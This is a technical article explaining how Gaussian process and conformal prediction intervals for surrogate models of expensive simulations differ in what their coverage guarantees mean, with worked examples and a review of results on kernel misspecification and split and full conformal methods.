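# Conformal prediction and Gaussian process intervals for surrogate models

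## Surrogate models and what a prediction interval promises

A surrogate model is a fast statistical approximation of a slow or expensive simulation or experiment, fitted to a limited number of runs. Engineers use surrogates in place of simulations of airflow over a wing, nuclear reactor safety or the current through a transistor, and particle physicists, chemists and epidemiologists use them similarly. Because a surrogate is an approximation, its user needs to know how far off each prediction may be. The usual way to express this is a prediction interval, which gives a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true output with a stated probability, such as 90%.

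Gaussian processes and conformal prediction both produce such intervals, but they start from different assumptions, and a 90% interval means something different under each, even around the same curve. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability model over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, so every prediction comes with a standard deviation and hence an interval. According to *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on surrogates, statisticians borrowed GPs from the geostatistics of the 1960s. Conformal prediction, whose mathematical framework Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in a 2005 book, takes any fitted model, measures its errors on data kept out of the fitting, and uses those errors to build an interval. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that it needs no assumptions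 about the model and very few about the data.

### Why anyone replaces a simulator

A single run of an industrial simulation code can take from an hour to several days, according to *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* (Jaber, Blot and colleagues, 2024), which uses a code that simulates how the steam generators of nuclear reactors clog up. That is manageable for one run, but some questions need a great many. *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) lists several: which settings give the fastest chip, what the average output is when the inputs vary at random around their targets, and how likely the output is to cross some threshold. An analyst could answer all of these by brute force with a million runs, but at one hour each they would take 114 years.

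A surrogate makes the brute-force approach possible. Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, report that for particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, a trained neural network takes microseconds to produce a number whose proper calculation takes minutes or even hours. *Historical Perspective* mentions motives other than speed, including expired software licences and overbooked supercomputers. It also mentions epidemics, where nobody can infect a real town to see what happens and even simulating one takes a lot of computation.

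A surrogate learns from a design, the set of input points at which someone ran the slow simulation. Koehler and Owen warn against the common habit of starting from one setting and changing one input at a time, because inputs interact. Raising either of two inputs may help while raising both hurts, and the best combination may be to raise one and lower the other, which an engineer who moves one input at a time might never try. So the runs should spread out. *Comparison of surrogate-based uncertainty quantification methods for computationally expensive simulators* (2015) recommends designs that fill the region of interest, such as a regular grid or a Latin hypercube (which cuts each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice). The analyst can also draw the points at random, a choice that will matter later. With the four to ten inputs that Koehler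 and Owen describe as usual in their semiconductor work, any design small enough to run leaves most of the space empty.

### A code without noise

Suppose a chemist measures the yield of a reaction ten times at the same temperature. The results scatter, so a sensible curve runs near the data points rather than through each of them. Even a chemist who knew the true average yield could not predict the eleventh measurement exactly, so the interval for that measurement has a minimum width that more data cannot reduce.

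Many simulation codes are deterministic. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989), in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, point out that rerunning such a code with the same inputs gives identical output. A second run therefore adds no information. The surrogate can interpolate, passing exactly through every output already computed, and its interval can shrink to nothing at those points. At any other input, the output is still one definite number, but nobody has computed it. Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems*, write that for simulators of fluids and reacting chemicals, the ideal prediction is a single value with no spread, and the remaining uncertainty comes from finite training data and the surrogate's limited capacity. Because this uncertainty is ignorance about a fixed quantity, it isn't obvious what a probability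 of 90% refers to.

Some statisticians doubt that a surrogate should interpolate exactly, even when the code is deterministic. *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments*, by Gramacy and Lee, recommends adding a small noise term, the nugget, to the GP so that it smooths the outputs instead of passing through every one. One of their examples is a code that searches numerically for the minimum of a function. It always gives the same answer for the same input, but for neighbouring inputs the search can get stuck in different local minima, so the output jumps about almost as if it were random. A surrogate that interpolates those jumps reproduces the errors of the search. Other simulators, such as epidemic models in which virtual people meet by chance, really are random, and using a nugget for them is uncontroversial. The case for it seems weaker when the code is smooth and well-behaved,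 though Gramacy and Lee would add it by default because the GP's other assumptions are rarely exact.

### Describing an interval

The nominal level of an interval is the coverage that its user asks for. Statisticians write it 1 − α, so α = 0.1 means 90%. The width is the distance between the two bounds. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a product with a predicted lifetime of 1,000 hours. Someone relying on that prediction would treat it very differently if the margin were 1 hour rather than 500 hours.

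Intervals are calibrated when the share of true outputs inside them matches the nominal level. Calibration alone is easy to achieve and doesn't make intervals useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a rule that ignores the data yet has exactly 90% coverage at every input, because it returns the entire number line 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. Users therefore also want intervals that are narrow and adaptive, meaning wide where the surrogate errs more and narrow where it errs less. A band of constant width is not adaptive, though it can be perfectly calibrated on average. Jaber and colleagues regard adaptivity as a main difficulty for conformal methods, whose standard versions often lack it.

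### Three kinds of coverage

"On average" is ambiguous because there is more than one thing to average over. Suppose a code has a single input that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Its output changes gently over most of the range and bends sharply near the upper end. Five teams each draw their own random design, fit a surrogate and compute 90% intervals at all ten inputs. Someone then runs the code at every input to check which intervals contain the true output.

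| Team's training set | Inputs 1 to 8 | Input 9 | Input 10 | Covered by this team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all inside | inside | inside | 10 of 10 |
| B | all inside | inside | outside | 9 of 10 |
| C | all inside | inside | outside | 9 of 10 |
| D | all inside | inside | outside | 9 of 10 |
| E | all inside | outside | outside | 8 of 10 |
| Covered at this input | 40 of 40 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 45 of 50 |

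The bottom right corner shows the marginal coverage, which is 45 of 50, or 90%, as the teams asked for. Marginal coverage averages over both random training sets and random test inputs. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) explains that the standard conformal guarantees are all marginal.

The last column shows training-conditional coverage, the share of random test inputs whose intervals contain the true value, given the one training set in hand. It is 100% for team A and 80% for team E. A real user is in the position of one of these teams but usually doesn't know which, because finding out would take many more runs of the slow code.

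The differences between rows can be much larger than in the table. In one of Gramacy and Lee's experiments, the true function was a sine curve with a narrow dip. They drew 100 random designs of ten points each, fitted an interpolating GP to each design, and recorded the share of the input range where the 90% intervals contained the true function. The median was 72%, and individual designs ranged from 6.5% to 99.6%. With an estimated nugget, the median rose to 89%, but the worst design still reached only 32%. They chose the function to violate the GP's assumption that the output varies in the same way across the input range, so these figures are closer to a stress test than to typical performance.

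The bottom row of the table shows coverage at a given input, which is the probability that the interval contains the true value there. It's 100% for inputs 1 to 8 and only 20% for input 10, where the code is hardest to predict. Marginal coverage hides this difference. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the problem with a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the clinic, the ranges can be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and overall coverage is still exactly 95%. Dubey and colleagues raise the same concern about collider physics, where intervals that are too wide in easy regions can offset intervals that are too narrow in hard ones, and the hard regions are often where precision matters most.

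Barber and colleagues review proofs that, when inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage at every input without either making assumptions about the data or producing intervals of infinite expected length. Much of the work on conformal prediction for surrogates still tries to approximate coverage at every input.

### What is random when the code is not

A deterministic code always returns the same output for the same input, so a probability statement about its output needs randomness from somewhere else. Koehler and Owen identified two options, which are to treat the function as random or to choose the inputs at random.

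A GP treats the function as random and the design, the outputs and the input of interest as fixed. If we drew many functions from the GP and kept only those that pass through the outputs already computed, the 90% interval at a given input would be the range containing the middle 90% of their values there. Its coverage is therefore an average over functions that are plausible under the model, at that input and for the data in hand. If the model is right, this is what a user would want to know.

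Nobody supposes that the code was drawn at random from such a collection, as Koehler and Owen acknowledge, so an interval's probability depends on the assumed model. They illustrate this with three runs of an unknown function, at inputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. They compute 95% intervals from a GP, then change only how quickly the correlation between two outputs fades with the distance between their inputs. Slower fading makes the intervals between the design points much narrower and faster fading makes them wider, although the data are the same. At most one of these sets of intervals can have a correct 95% level. For atomistic simulations in chemistry, *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes some misfit between model and reality as nearly certain.

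Conformal prediction treats the inputs as random. The function can be fixed, unknown and highly irregular, and it is given no probability distribution. The analyst draws the design points at random and the test input is another such draw, so the output at the test input is random only because the test input is. A 90% guarantee means that over many repetitions, each with a fresh training set and a fresh test input, the interval contains the true output at least 90% of the time. This is called marginal coverage. Once the training set and the test input are both fixed, nothing is random, and the interval either contains the code's output or doesn't.

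The conformal guarantee does not depend on having chosen the right model, but it holds only on average over the test inputs, not for the particular input a user cares about. It also depends on where the test inputs come from, so coverage averaged over the whole input range does not carry over to an optimiser that repeatedly samples one corner of it.

Checking a GP's intervals also requires averaging over inputs. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, observe that a GP gives some probability to every range of outputs at an untried input, so a single run there can never refute it, however extreme the result. One can measure the share of fresh inputs at which the intervals contain the true output, and a share far from the intended level counts against the model. The design points can't be used for this check, because an interpolating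 GP reproduces them exactly, so coverage there is 100% whatever the quality of the intervals elsewhere. Pion and Vazquez treat the function as fixed and use the GP only to construct predictive distributions. They assess calibration over random inputs and also score the accuracy and sharpness of the predictions.

Conformal prediction does require exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points, including the test point, must not change their joint distribution. Under this condition, if the input and output of each run and of the test case were written on cards and shuffled, nothing on the cards would help anyone guess which was the test case. Independent random draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Random draws without replacement from a finite set are too, although they aren't independent, since an item drawn once can't be drawn again. Among cases the model has not seen,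 the test case is therefore equally likely to have the largest error, the smallest, or any rank in between.

Jaber and colleagues note that a plain random design meets the exchangeability condition. A regular grid does not, because one random input is easy to pick out among twenty evenly spaced ones. A design also fails the condition if an engineer has added runs wherever the surrogate looked worst. Neither design is a problem for a GP interval, which takes the design points as given, however they were chosen.

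## What a Gaussian process interval guarantees

If the function is a draw from the assumed process, a GP interval contains the true output with exactly the nominal probability at every input, however few runs the analyst has. No real simulator is such a draw, so in practice it matters how far the coverage can depart from the nominal level when the assumed process is only roughly right, and whether fitting the process to the outputs limits that error.

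### From kernel to interval

The analyst first chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = τ² exp(−h² / 2ℓ²)

Here h is the distance between the two inputs, τ² is the variance of the output at any input, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Analysts often give each input variable its own length-scale. Functions drawn from this process are smooth, with derivatives of every order. The Matérn kernels, the main alternative, add a smoothness parameter ν, with smaller values giving rougher functions.

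Suppose the slow code has run at n design points. To keep the formulas short, assume that the process has mean zero (an analyst who expects some other average can subtract it first). Then at a new input x:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the column of n outputs, K is the matrix of covariances between all pairs of design points, and k(x) is the column of covariances between x and each design point. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and K⁻¹ is the inverse of K.

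The posterior mean m(x) is the surrogate's prediction, a weighted sum of the outputs with weights that depend on the kernel. The posterior variance σ²(x) is k(x, x), the variance before any runs, minus the reduction due to the runs. It is zero at a design point and close to k(x, x) far from all design points. The interval is m(x) ± zσ(x), where z comes from the normal distribution and equals 1.645 for 90% and 1.96 for 95%. If the outputs are noisy, or if the analyst uses a nugget, the noise variance is added to the diagonal of K.

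For example, suppose τ = 2, the code has been run once and returned 3, and the output at x has a correlation of 0.8 with the output of that run. The prediction is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The posterior variance is 4 × (1 − 0.8²) = 1.44, so σ(x) = 1.2 and the 90% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.4. If the code had returned 30 instead, the prediction would be 24, but σ(x) would still be 1.2.

The formula for the posterior variance σ²(x) does not include the observed outputs y. For a given kernel, the interval's width therefore depends only on the inputs chosen for the runs, and an engineer can map the widths before running the code. Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, call this clearly undesirable, because two wildly different functions get intervals of the same size if the inputs are the same.

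### How the outputs reach the width

The outputs can affect the width only through the hyperparameters. Most analysts choose these by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values under which the observed outputs were most probable. The quantity to maximise is

log L = −½ yᵀ K⁻¹ y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π

The first term penalises kernels under which the outputs would be surprisingly large or wiggly. The second penalises kernels that spread probability over too wide a range of possible outputs, and the last is a constant.

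The best value of the variance has a closed form, τ̂² = yᵀR⁻¹y / n, where R is the matrix of correlations between design points, so that K = τ²R. In the example with one run, an output of 3 gives τ̂ = 3 and σ(x) = 1.8, while an output of 30 gives τ̂ = 30 and σ(x) = 18. One run is too few to estimate a variance in practice, but the intervals scale the same way with fifty. If all the outputs are ten times as large, the intervals are ten times as wide.

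Because τ̂ multiplies σ(x) at every input, a surprising output in one region widens the intervals everywhere by the same proportion. Fitted length-scales can change the relative widths at different inputs, but with an ordinary kernel they too apply to the whole space. So poor predictions in one region never widen the intervals in that region alone.

### The exact guarantee and its price

In *Robust Prediction Variance Estimation for Gaussian Process Regression Under Covariance Smoothness Misspecification*, Rivera (2026) states that if f is drawn from a GP with a known kernel, then at each x, f(x) lies between m(x) − zσ(x) and m(x) + zσ(x) with probability 1 − α. The guarantee does not require a large sample or a random design.

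Even then the 90% is an average over functions. Errors at neighbouring inputs tend to be correlated, so the intervals might contain the truth over 97% of the input range for one function and over 75% for another. The guarantee also applies to each input separately, so the chance that the whole curve stays inside the band is lower than 90%, often much lower.

If the kernel is wrong, so are the weights in the prediction. Rivera shows that the true mean squared error at x is then the error of the best possible linear prediction plus an extra term,

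(λ − λ\*)ᵀ Σ\* (λ − λ\*)

where λ holds the weights that the analyst used, λ\* the ideal ones, and Σ\* the true covariances of the outputs. This term is never negative. The formula for σ²(x) uses the assumed kernel throughout and leaves it out. Rivera concludes that intervals from a wrong kernel cover less than their nominal level. That seems too sweeping, because an overestimated variance can more than make up for poor weights, and several of the results below are about intervals that are too wide.

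### Ways for the model to be wrong

The simplest mistake is a wrong variance τ². It leaves the prediction unchanged and scales every interval by the same factor, so a single multiplier would correct the error. A nominal 90% interval has 59% coverage if τ is half what it should be, and 99.9% if τ is double.

A wrong length-scale does more damage because it also affects the prediction. If the length-scale is too long, the model gives distant runs too much weight as evidence about x. In the one-run example with a squared-exponential kernel, doubling ℓ raises the correlation from 0.8 to about 0.95 and cuts σ(x) from 1.2 to 0.65. Halving ℓ lowers the correlation to 0.41 and raises σ(x) to 1.82. Koehler and Owen's three-run example works the same way. Multiplying all the interval widths by one constant can't correct the error, because the error changes the widths by different factors at different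 distances from the design.

Smoothness is harder to get right, since the data often contain little information about it. Rivera notes that the likelihood can be nearly flat in the Matérn parameter ν when the model includes a nugget, and that many practitioners therefore fix ν at one of a few customary values. If the kernel is smoother than the function, σ(x) shrinks too quickly as runs accumulate. Rivera distinguishes this problem from ordinary uncertainty about fitted hyperparameters, which adds an error that fades roughly in proportion to 1/n when the form of the kernel is right. More data need not remove the effect of assuming the wrong smoothness. In *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, Pion and Vazquez (2024) found that the GP's intervals for the two-input Goldstein-Price test function generally became more overconfident as the assumed smoothness increased.

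Many functions, such as Gramacy and Lee's sine curve with a narrow dip, also behave differently in different places. The usual kernels are stationary, meaning the covariance depends only on how far apart two inputs are, not on where they are. Suppose a surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 1 over 80% of the input space and 3 over the rest, and the analyst uses one interval width everywhere. If that width achieves 90% coverage overall, coverage would be about 98% where the errors are small and 57% where they are large.

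*Covariance-Boosted Gaussian Processes for Spatiotemporal Irregularities* (2026) reports that such local irregularities typically lead to overconfidence. It corrects for this by multiplying the posterior covariance by a scalar after the fit, leaving the kernel unchanged. This can make the intervals wide enough. But if one factor applies to the whole domain, it widens the intervals in calm and rough regions in the same proportion, and the illustration above shows how much of the imbalance would remain.

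Lastly, the errors may not be normal. The value of z assumes that they are, so a GP can have the right mean and variance at every input and still be miscalibrated. Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The 90% interval would still cover almost exactly 90%, but the 50% interval would cover about 61% and the 99% interval only 97.4%. Checking the GP at 90% would therefore not reveal the problem, and someone who relied on the 99% interval to rule out a rare failure would see misses more than twice as often as expected.

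Pion and Vazquez found a similar problem in an experiment with 150 runs of the Goldstein-Price function. They tried many random settings of the GP's variance and length-scales, and none gave exactly the nominal coverage at every level. Stretching the intervals can correct the coverage at any one level, so the mismatch must come from the shape of the error distribution, and fitting the same model better can't remove it. A mixture of smooth and rough regions would produce such heavy tails even if the errors within each region were normal.

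### What fitting the scale protects against

Karvonen and colleagues study whether maximum likelihood can compensate for a poor kernel when the function is fixed and deterministic and its outputs are exact, the setting that matters most for surrogates. They fit only the scale τ, keep the rest of the kernel fixed, and examine what happens as n grows.

Their argument uses a norm, ‖f‖, that every kernel defines on functions. It is larger for functions that are bigger or rougher by that kernel's standard, and infinite for functions that are too rough. Let s(x) be the posterior standard deviation computed with τ = 1. It equals the largest error that the surrogate can make at x on any function whose norm is at most 1. So for any function with a finite norm,

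|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ s(x)

The error bound ‖f‖ s(x) involves no probability, so a user who knew ‖f‖ would have a guaranteed interval at every input. The actual interval replaces ‖f‖ with the maximum likelihood estimate τ̂ = ‖m‖ / √n, where m is the surrogate and n is the number of runs. The surrogate has the smallest norm of all functions that pass through the outputs, so ‖m‖ can't exceed ‖f‖. It also stays away from zero as long as the design keeps a point at which the function isn't zero. So τ̂ falls like 1/√n, and the error bound, measured in posterior standard deviations τ̂ s(x), grows like √n.

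Karvonen and colleagues obtain nearly the same limit for functions too rough to have a finite norm, if the design points are evenly spread and the function meets some technical conditions. Let a be the order of smoothness built into the kernel, b the function's actual order and d the number of inputs. With a fixed scale, the error relative to the posterior standard deviation can grow like n^((a−b)/d). With a fitted scale, it grows no faster than √n, apart from logarithmic factors, however large the gap between a and b. For example, with one input, a = 3 and b = 1, the fixed scale allows growth like n², so at 100 runs the two rates are 10,000 for the fixed scale and 10 for the fitted scale, before constants and logarithms. The fitted scale τ̂ limits the growth because it increases with n when the function is much rougher than the kernel assumes.

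The intervals can also be too wide. For functions sufficiently smoother than the kernel assumes, the error shrinks faster than the interval, and in the limit every interval contains the truth, whatever its nominal level. Karvonen and colleagues call this asymptotic underconfidence. It leads the user to waste runs seeking precision that the surrogate already has.

Pion and Vazquez (2024) read these results as showing that maximum likelihood is generally not too optimistic. That is fair in comparison with a fixed scale. But the theorem only limits how fast the ratio can grow, and if it grew like √n, every interval would eventually miss. Numerical examples by Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this limit is pessimistic. They estimated integrals of one-dimensional functions from up to 256 points and found overconfidence when the function was rougher than the class matched to the kernel. When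 it was smoother, errors and intervals mostly shrank together. Their theorems do not extend to fitted length-scales, which practically every surrogate has.

### Fitting the smoothness or the length-scale

Theory about these other hyperparameters exists mainly for noisy data. *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets* (Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2013) describes a function by an infinite list of coefficients, much like a Fourier series, in which later coefficients describe finer detail. The analyst sees each coefficient with random noise added. The Gaussian prior gives later coefficients smaller variances, and the analyst uses maximum likelihood to choose how quickly the variances fall, which amounts to choosing a smoothness. The paper then studies how often the true function lies in the ball around the posterior mean that holds, say, 95% of the posterior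 probability.

For some functions, the ball's coverage tends to zero. Szabó and colleagues construct such functions by putting long runs of zeros among the coefficients. At any given level, noise hides all coefficients beyond a certain point. If that point falls at the end of a run of zeros, the visible part of the function looks smoother than the whole. Maximum likelihood then selects too much smoothness, which makes the ball too small to account for the hidden coefficients. Widening the ball by a constant factor does not help.

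Coverage returns under the polished tail condition. For every N beyond some starting point, the sum of squared coefficients from N onwards must be at most a fixed multiple of the sum from N to ρN, where ρ is a constant of at least 2. This means the detail hidden by the noise can't be much larger than an estimate based on the last visible coefficients. Under this condition, balls widened by a suitable constant contain the function with probability tending to one.

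One of several arguments that exceptions are rare is that a function drawn from any of the priors considered satisfies the condition with probability one. This will persuade people who already accept the prior, but it isn't much evidence about a simulator. If a simulator has a sharp transition that no run has come near, the condition is an assumption about its behavior in that unobserved region.

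With the squared-exponential kernel, the sets usually fail to cover the true function. *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors* (Hadji and Szábo, 2019) uses the same noisy setting, with a prior that closely approximates this kernel and a length-scale fitted by maximum likelihood. It considers self-similar functions, whose coefficients shrink at a steady polynomial rate without gaps. These functions are well-behaved, and the previous paper's method covers them. Here the coverage tends to zero for all of them, even if the analyst widens the sets by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n). This happens because the prior's variances fall exponentially while the function's squared coefficients fall only polynomially, and the fitted length-scale is too long to compensate.

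Hadji and Szábo also simulated ordinary regression with noisy measurements at random inputs. They recorded how often the 95% interval contained the true function at three chosen inputs, over 100 repetitions. At one input, coverage was good at every sample size. At another, it fell from 84% with 100 measurements to 57% with 1,000. At the third, the function's highest point, it was never above 1%. The intervals narrowed as the data accumulated, but the smoothed curve still underestimated the peak.

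They prove that coverage recovers in three situations:

- The function is analytic, which makes its coefficients shrink exponentially like the prior's variances. A constant widening factor is then enough.
- The function satisfies the polished tail condition and the analyst widens the sets by a multiple of log n.
- The function is self-similar and the analyst shortens the fitted length-scale, by multiplying the estimated inverse-scale parameter by log n, and also widens the sets by a constant.

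In the simulation, widening the intervals by a factor of log n brought coverage at the peak, the hardest point, to between 96% and 100%, but with 1,000 measurements it made them about seven times as wide. Adjusting the length-scale, which looks best in theory, made them a little over twice as wide and left coverage at the peak at only 50%.

These two papers don't cover exact outputs. A surrogate that interpolates can't smooth away a peak at a point where the code has already run, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to deterministic simulators. Such a surrogate could still smooth away peaks between runs, wherever the length-scale fitted to the visible variation is too long to capture finer detail.

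### Repairs inside the GP framework

One simple precaution is to assume less smoothness than one believes the function has. According to Szabó and colleagues, a prior rougher than the truth typically gives good coverage, while a smoother one can give none at all. They also point out that a rougher prior makes predictions worse, and that because the true smoothness is unknown, one can't tell how rough the prior needs to be. For a surrogate of an unfamiliar code, a Matérn kernel with a modest ν still seems a safer default than the squared-exponential kernel.

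The analyst can also choose the hyperparameters by cross-validation, removing one run at a time, predicting it from the others, and dividing the error by the GP's posterior standard deviation there. If these standardized errors are typically around 2 instead of 1, the scale is too small by about a factor of two. Rivera cites work by Bachoc in which cross-validation was more robust than maximum likelihood when the kernel was wrong. However, its estimates vary more, which matters when there are only a few dozen runs. Pion and Vazquez (2025) describe a method by Acharki and colleagues that tunes the hyperparameters until the leave-one-out coverage reaches a target, then adjusts the intervals at the chosen level. It requires two GPs, one for the lower bound and one for the upper.

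Pion and Vazquez also report a comparison by Petit and colleagues, who found that several likelihood-based and leave-one-out criteria performed about equally well with Matérn kernels, and that the choice of model family often mattered more than the choice of criterion. This fits the Goldstein-Price experiment, where no sampled setting was calibrated. Cross-validation can find the best model in a family, but it can't remove assumptions that the whole family shares, such as stationarity and normality.

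A fully Bayesian analyst averages over a probability distribution for the hyperparameters instead of choosing one value. When only the scale is uncertain, and has the customary prior density proportional to 1/τ², Karvonen and colleagues give the exact result, in which the prediction stays the same and a Student's t distribution with n degrees of freedom replaces the normal. For a 90% interval, z = 1.645 becomes about 1.81 with 10 runs and 1.68 with 50, making the interval 10% and 2% wider, respectively. The difference disappears with many runs, so the results on overconfidence apply here as well. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about the scale but not for the possibility that every kernel under consideration is wrong.

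Rivera's proposal corrects the variance for misspecified smoothness. It uses a calibration ratio to diagnose misspecification and extrapolates that ratio to the inputs where predictions are needed. In simulations against four other estimators of the prediction variance, the corrected version generally did best, and its advantage grew with the error in the assumed smoothness. When the kernel was right, the correction could make the intervals wider than necessary. Many users would accept that risk because the smoothness is rarely known.

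If the main problem is the shape of the errors, the analyst can replace the normal distribution. Pion and Vazquez (2025) keep the GP's posterior mean and fit a generalised normal distribution to its standardised cross-validated errors. The new distribution has an extra shape parameter that makes the tails heavier or lighter. A user can choose a large plausible variance to be cautious, or the parameter values that fit best overall to get calibration at all levels. The method gives a smooth distribution at every input, which suits optimisation algorithms that decide where to run the code next. But the shape and scale are the same for all inputs, so the relative widths of the intervals still come from the original GP.

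Capone, Hirche and Pleiss (2023), in *Sharp Calibrated Gaussian Processes*, change the relative widths too. One GP, fitted as usual, supplies the prediction. A second GP with different hyperparameters supplies only a standard deviation, and the analyst tunes it on held-out data in two steps:

1. For each candidate set of hyperparameters, compute the second GP's standard deviation at every held-out point, divide the errors by it, and find the multiplier that leaves the desired share of errors below the bound.
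2. Among the candidates, which are now all calibrated on the held-out data, keep the one whose bounds lie closest to the prediction on average.

Because the length-scale can change, the widths near the design and far from it can change by different factors. Ordinary rescaling can't do this.

They tested the method on seven public regression data sets, with 100 repetitions each. Its 95% intervals were about a third to just over half as wide as those of a GP whose standard deviation was rescaled on the held-out data, with about the same calibration error. The unadjusted GP's intervals were 1.4 to 6.5 times as wide as the rescaled ones, so the fitted GP greatly overestimated its uncertainty on these data sets. On one data set, the new method's log-likelihood score was much worse than that of plain rescaling, possibly because its narrower distributions assigned very low density to some values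 far from the predictions.

Capone and colleagues prove that the coverage of each bound is within 1/(c + 1) of its target, where c is the number of held-out points. With 20 held-out runs, that is about 5 percentage points. The proof draws on conformal prediction, so the probability is an average over random inputs and no longer applies at each one. The same held-out points determine both the multiplier and the hyperparameters, and picking the narrowest of many candidates can favour those that fit the points by luck. The measured calibration errors show no sign of a serious problem, but these data sets were large compared with most designs. Someone with 40 runs of a slow code would have to withhold perhaps 10 from the surrogate to tune its intervals, which would make its predictions less accurate.

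## What a conformal interval guarantees

A wrong kernel or non-normal errors can make a GP interval unreliable, but they don't affect the guarantee of a conformal interval, which depends on ranking the surrogate's errors.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the simplest version. The analyst divides the runs at random into a training set and a calibration set of n runs, and then proceeds in four steps:

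1. Fit the surrogate to the training set alone, which gives a prediction m(x) at every input x.
2. Compute a conformal score for each calibration run, a number that grows as the run disagrees more with the surrogate. The usual score is the absolute error, |y − m(x)|.
3. Sort the n scores and find q, the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
4. At any new input x, report the interval from m(x) − q to m(x) + q.

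Suppose an engineer has 60 runs, trains the surrogate on 41 of them and keeps 19 for calibration. The 19 absolute errors, in order of size, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6 and 4.0. For a 90% interval, k = 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 2.6. If the surrogate predicts 12 at a new input, the interval runs from 9.4 to 14.6. Every other prediction gets the same margin.

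The largest error does not affect this margin. If it were 400 instead of 4.0, the interval would be the same. The method therefore limits how often the true value falls outside the interval, but not how far outside it falls.

The calibration runs must be kept out of the training data. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that a model's errors on its own training points are typically smaller than its errors on new ones, so intervals based on training errors contain the true value less often than they should. An interpolating surrogate matches its training data exactly, so intervals based on its training errors would have zero width.

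### The rank argument

The proof of the guarantee starts with the n calibration runs and the new case, which make n + 1 cases in total. The engineer fitted the surrogate without any of them, so if the cases are exchangeable, their scores are too. The score of the new case is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to n + 1 (the largest).

The interval contains the new output exactly when the new score is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when the new score has rank k or lower among all n + 1 scores, which has probability k/(n + 1). Because k is at least (1 − α)(n + 1), the coverage is at least 1 − α. In the example, it is 18/20, or exactly 90%.

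If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage also can't exceed 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), because rounding up adds less than 1 to k. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) give this bound in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

The argument also explains why the rule uses n + 1 rather than n. With 20 calibration errors, the 18th smallest is at least as large as 90% of them, but a new error falls below it with probability only 18/21, or 86%. The rule therefore uses the 19th smallest, which raises the probability to 19/21, or 90.5%.

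The proof holds even for a surrogate that predicts zero everywhere, though its intervals would be very wide. It also holds for any score computed from the training runs, not only the absolute error. For example, dividing the error by the GP's posterior standard deviation makes the interval width vary with the input. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because it determines whether the valid intervals are also useful.

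### How few errors are too few

When k is larger than n, there is no kth score to pick, so Barber and colleagues set the margin to infinity. The margin is finite only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 errors for a 90% interval, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

With 18 calibration errors, for instance, a new error is the largest of the 19 with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. Even a margin equal to the largest calibration error would therefore cover only 94.7% of new cases, just short of 95%. The data give no information about how far a new error might exceed the largest one.

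A GP can give a 99.9% interval after 20 runs only because it uses the normal distribution to fill in the tail, which 20 runs are too few to show. Neither this interval nor the infinite conformal one is satisfying for someone who needs to rule out rare failures from a few dozen runs, but the infinite interval accurately describes what the runs establish without a model.

### Methods that train on every run

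Holding out a third of the runs is a serious drawback when each one takes a day. Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret (2026), in *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, recommend avoiding data splitting in this field for that reason. Jaber and colleagues make the same point and add that an analyst who also wants to test the intervals must set aside a third group of runs. Several other methods make better use of the data but require extra fitting.

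Full conformal prediction is the oldest of these methods. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes split conformal prediction as a special case of it that statisticians recognised only later. To decide whether a candidate output y belongs in the interval at x, the analyst adds (x, y) to the data, refits the surrogate to all n + 1 cases and compares their errors. The interval includes y if its error is among the k smallest. Repeating this for many candidates traces out the interval. If the fitting method does not depend on the order of the data, the fit with the true output as the candidate treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the rank argument applies and the coverage is at least 1 − α.

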